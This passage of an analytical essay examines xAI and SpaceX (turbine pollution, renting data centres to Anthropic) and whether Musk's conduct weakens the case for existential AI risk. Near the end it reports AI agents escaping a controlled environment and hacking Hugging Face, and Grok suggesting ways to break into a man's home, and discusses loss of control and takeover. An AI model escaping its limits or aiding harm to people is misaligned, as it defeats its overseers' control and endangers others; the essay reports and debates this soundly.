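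xAI said that the turbines were temporary and complied with the law, and local officials accepted that it could run temporary units for up to 364 days without a permit. The company also promised pollution controls that would make the plant the cleanest of its kind in the country. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, announced in June 2025 that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines the following month. xAI later installed more across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second site, Colossus II.

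The dispute has since reached the courts, and the US government has cited national security. The Pentagon is an xAI customer, so the government has an interest in xAI's computers. But that interest doesn't settle whether xAI needed permits, and xAI could serve the Pentagon with cleaner power.

Gerard told The Tech Report that xAI's turbines in Memphis were "pumping out nitrous oxide" and had caused "a massive rise in asthma" among local people, and that xAI chose the area because its residents were poor and it thought it could push them around. He presumably meant nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and irritate the lungs, since nitrous oxide is laughing gas. The turbines may well have made some people's asthma worse, but Memphis had a serious asthma problem before xAI arrived, and showing a massive rise would take health records from before and after. The site also had a large empty factory,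 which would be reason enough to choose it. Gerard's basic complaint, that xAI ran a power plant beside people who had little say in it, is better supported.

### From rival to landlord

Gerard said in the same interview that "there wasn't that much demand for Grok", so Musk was renting the data centres to Anthropic and, he had heard, to Google. He was right about Anthropic, which pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after lower initial payments, under agreements signed in May 2026. He seems to have been right about Google too, since *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*, by The Transcript Desk, lists a deal with Google alongside Anthropic's.

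SpaceX describes the arrangement as flexibility, saying it has enough capacity left for its own models and was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. But a company struggling to meet demand for its chatbot would be unlikely to rent 325,000 processors to a competitor. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* similarly calls the rented capacity "dormant" and argues that the deal shows the data centres have value whatever happens to Grok.

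That value is awkward for Gerard, who went on to say that "there aren't so many people wanting this stuff" and that AI companies build data centres first and look for customers afterwards. xAI may have done that, and people did not want much more Grok. But Anthropic evidently wanted more computers and was willing to pay xAI $15 billion a year, nearly as much as SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses took in during 2025.

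Gerard would probably reply that Anthropic is spending its investors' money and will stop paying SpaceX when they stop investing. After the first three months, the contract lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. At the full rate, SpaceX can therefore count on about $3.75 billion in further payments at any point, not the roughly $44 billion it would collect over the full term.

Musk said in March that xAI "was not built right" the first time, according to CleanTechnica (2026), and in August he reportedly admitted that it had fallen behind. The Information's *SpaceXAI Exodus, OpenAI’s Apple Partnership Sours, iPhone Engineer on Apple’s Roadmap* (2026) covered staff departures in May. In June the outlet described Musk firing researchers over unrealistic deadlines and employees using personal accounts to access Anthropic's models.

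Some commentators are more positive about Grok. Grok 4.5 appeared in July, and in August the hosts of *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, counted Grok among the market's strong competitors, according to Shortform's *Anthropic's $2T IPO, Zuck's AI Manifesto, Nvidia's $500B AI Bet, Grok's Comeback* (2026). After the offering, SpaceX went ahead with buying Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. In the prospectus, SpaceX had valued Cursor at $60 billion, payable in SpaceX shares, and said that Cursor's records of how programmers work with AI could improve Grok.

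Catching up is expensive. SpaceX put $7.72 billion into AI in the first quarter of 2026, 76 per cent of its capital spending. Three months of rent from Anthropic at the full rate would cover about half of that AI spending.

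## Does Musk's record count against the case for existential risk?

Musk warned about AI years before he had a model to sell. In 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to "summoning the demon". The next year he pledged $10 million to AI safety research, which 80,000 Hours calls unprecedented at the time, and asked President Obama for regulation in a private meeting. He fell out with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who called him a speciesist for insisting that humans had to survive.

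The same worry led Musk and Altman to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk on their reasoning. They decided that many competing systems would be safer than a few in corporate hands, because good systems could help stop bad ones. That is a reasonable answer to people misusing AI but a poor one to AI that nobody can control, since every extra laboratory building such a system adds another chance for something to go wrong.

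In 2017 Musk posted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", according to Fortune (2023). In March 2023, about two weeks after founding xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. That November he was the celebrity guest at Britain's AI summit, days before xAI gave Grok to its first testers. GZERO Media (2023) said he had long "played it both ways". By 2025 he was calling the annihilation of humanity by killer robots "20% likely. Maybe 10%". When he launched Grok 4, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

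By 2026 Musk no longer talked as though anyone could stop AI's advance. In July he told The Economist that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that one could be sad about it or "join the club", according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). In August, at his first meeting with Cursor's staff, he reportedly said that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Pearl's *Not 'Used to Losing'* (2026) attributes this account to The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders. Musk said similar things publicly in October, when he told Isaacson that the threat remained, that no individual could halt the race and that taking part might at least let him steer it, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview. On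 2 December he still listed AI, alongside natural disasters and world war, among the things that might bring humanity close to extinction, according to Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026).

Musk seems less sure than he once was that losing control of AI would be a disaster. He used to warn that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer's main system. In October he suggested that this could count as success if superintelligence then spread beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He still says he worries about safety, but this view is much closer to Page's position than to the one Musk defended in 2015.

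### The argument from his conduct

A sceptic can build an argument on this record:

1. Musk says that AI might wipe out humanity.
2. Anyone who believed this would release AI with great care.
3. Musk's company releases it with very little.
4. So the warnings don't guide what he does, and they must serve another purpose, such as publicity or holding back rivals.
5. So there is no serious danger to warn about.

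Castor and Gerard's case against Altman roughly covers the first four steps, but Gerard is not known to have made that argument about Musk. They don't rely on the fifth step, since they dismiss an AI takeover mainly because of what they think the technology can't do.

Others have made the charge against Musk. Neowin's *The hypocrisy of Elon Musk and his vision of an AI doomsday* suggests that for years "he was warning us about himself". A reader commenting on Greenspun's blog saw the campaign for regulation as "a desire to slow down everyone else". That suspicion is fair for the 2023 letter, which Musk signed when he had a new AI company to build. It explains his warnings in 2014 less well, because he then had no AI company of his own that a slowdown could help.

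### Careless, but probably sincere

The charge of carelessness is easy to support. By July 2025 xAI had published no safety research, and as far as 80,000 Hours could tell, it had two dedicated safety researchers. AI Lab Watch, which grades AI developers on safety, gave xAI the worst score of any leading company. Babuschkin, the xAI engineer, described the tone Musk set as "a maniacal sense of urgency".

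Musk has since suggested that competing laboratories spend a week or two examining each other's most advanced models before release, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), an internet forum post summarizing his interview with the Economist. xAI would have struggled to do this with Grok 4, which it released about a week after training finished.

Insincerity is harder to show, because people often act against what they believe. 80,000 Hours thinks Musk still believes in the danger but is too competitive, and holds too many grudges, to slow down. Building AI can also be consistent with that belief, since staying out won't make anyone safer if AI is coming whatever he does.

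Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, replies that if AI is bound to escape control, it can't matter who builds it first. That doesn't follow, because parents eventually lose control of their children and it still matters who brings them up. Musk told Isaacson that he wants to give AI a love of truth and a curiosity about the universe, so that it will find humanity worth keeping.

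But this only works if Musk is better than his rivals at shaping an AI, and Grok suggests that he isn't. In the same interview, he warned that forcing a model to accept contradictory things as true would drive it mad, like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. xAI had told Grok to be truthful but also to ignore sources that said Musk spread misinformation. After the July posts, Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes, said that prompting a model into right-wing politics turns it into a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions".

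Musk's entry into the AI race could also increase the risk of extinction. If another fast competitor raised that risk by one percentage point, that would amount to about 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Nobody can measure such a change, but it could be above zero even if the race is "happening anyway".

### Does doom sell?

The idea that warnings are advertising makes some sense, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked another company, The News International reported that some observers pointed to OpenAI's planned stock market flotation as a reason for it to stress the models' capabilities.

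Newport (2026), a computer scientist who hosts a podcast, doubts that apocalyptic talk was ever a calculated strategy. He argues that it looks bad for business and that AI executives picked it up from Silicon Valley communities preoccupied with extinction. In May he thought they were backing away from it because of upcoming share offerings, hostile public opinion and more sceptical journalists. Musk fits this account fairly well. He told The Economist to "look on the bright side" a month after SpaceX began selling shares to the public, when predicting doom should have been most useful to him as advertising.

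Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits this account badly. On 12 September, while Anthropic was planning its own share offering, he published an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. Altman agreed, and so did Musk, who replied "Dario is right" (Bates, 2026). President Trump then called the premise a "sick conspiracy". According to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea against Trump by 17 September. Grech thought Musk had lost nothing by agreeing with Amodei, though it is also hard to see how he benefited.

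Some companies probably gain from frightening people, which is a reason to check their claims against evidence from people with nothing to sell. But a company can also profit from fear of a real danger, as burglar alarm companies do.

### The case without Musk

The argument for existential risk doesn't depend on Musk's credibility. Its premises are that companies may soon build systems more capable than people, that they can't reliably choose the goals such systems end up with, and that a capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction. Competition leaves companies less time to find and fix the problem.

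Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told 80,000 Hours that modern AIs are "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the training process but not what comes out of it, so they can't find a faulty line of code and correct it. A sceptic who rejects any of these claims has to say what is wrong with it. Musk's behaviour is mostly relevant to the claim about competition, where it supports the people who are worried.

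Insiders' conduct can be evidence of what they know. Musk sees xAI's models before the public does, so his haste might mean that he has found nothing alarming. This would be stronger evidence if he had no other reason to hurry, but he has money and pride at stake. Insiders also disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

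### His critics among the worried

Many of Musk's harshest critics take the danger more seriously than he does. Years before xAI existed, a LessWrong post called *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that founding a rival to DeepMind was a mistake. It said DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work. With a competitor close behind, each side would trust itself more than the other and skip safety steps to build advanced AI first, and OpenAI's published research would help more competitors catch up. The writer had asked people worried about AI about the original plan and found nobody who would defend it as their own opinion.

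The post also admits that Musk had listened to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and then spent his money on what the writer thought most likely to make the problem worse. A sceptic could fairly use this against the movement. Its warnings may have helped start the race it feared, although that wouldn't make them false.

Yudkowsky has since accused Musk and Altman of racing to be "the God Emperor of the Earth", according to The Irish Times' *Going to hell in a handcart pushed by sentient AI* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote after the July posts that he had expected very little of xAI, "but not like this", and that three escalating scandals looked like "enemy action". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, became more worried about doom because of Musk. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he says the danger comes from an impulsive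 man with great power and poor control over his AI, which needn't be very smart.

80,000 Hours calls the July episode a warning shot, meaning a survivable failure that should prompt action before a larger one. Its reasons are that more powerful systems are coming, that nobody can reliably control them, and that companies have too little incentive to be careful. The charity adds that people are "only as safe as our least safe frontier AI company".

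This reading is partly right. xAI could not predict how a few lines of text would change Grok's behaviour, and took 16 hours to stop it. An equally careless change to an AI that runs computer systems could do far more damage. But Grok had no plan and did not resist being switched off, so the episode is weak evidence about whether an AI would try to take over. Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned racist on Twitter in 2016 and was taken down after 16 hours too. 80,000 Hours cites Tay to show that the industry doesn't learn. A sceptic could reply that chatbots had been producing offensive posts for nine years without threatening civilisation.

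### Harm now

Sceptics also argue that worry about future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Castor and Gerard make this complaint about harm to workers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also dismiss talk of extinction. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast, they criticise a panel on AI's existential threat hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders.

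The 80,000 Hours video gives them some support. Its presenter says deep concern about "chatbots saying bad words" wasn't why he made it, though he adds that these aren't harmless. Grok suggested ways to break into Will Stancil's home, and Stancil might consider such harms more urgent than the presenter does.

However, talk of extinction does not seem to be what protects xAI. In the turbine dispute, the government cited national security. Lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images have also gone ahead despite the talk of doom, and in July xAI itself sued a user over such images, according to the technology policy site Techdirt. Concerns about extinction and about present harms can even call for the same remedy. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, mainly because he fears catastrophe, but they could also use it to object to a tool that undresses real people. Politicians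 have limited time, so the two concerns do compete for attention, but that is a dispute about priorities and does not settle whether the future danger exists.

### From bad posts to break-ins

Castor and Gerard's doubts about the technology, if justified, would be a much better objection than anything about Musk. They were easier to share in 2023, when language models mostly produced text for people to read. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei cited the incident in his essay as evidence of how hard such systems have become to control.

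OpenAI may have liked looking powerful, but it also took a legal risk by admitting that its software broke into someone else's. The break-in is better evidence for existential risk than MechaHitler was, because the agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, whereas Grok only wrote vile things when people talked to it. The break-in was still a long way from a threat to humanity. Sceptics can reasonably doubt that such agents will ever be able to defeat every attempt to stop them, but they can no longer base that doubt on the idea that a language model is just autocomplete.
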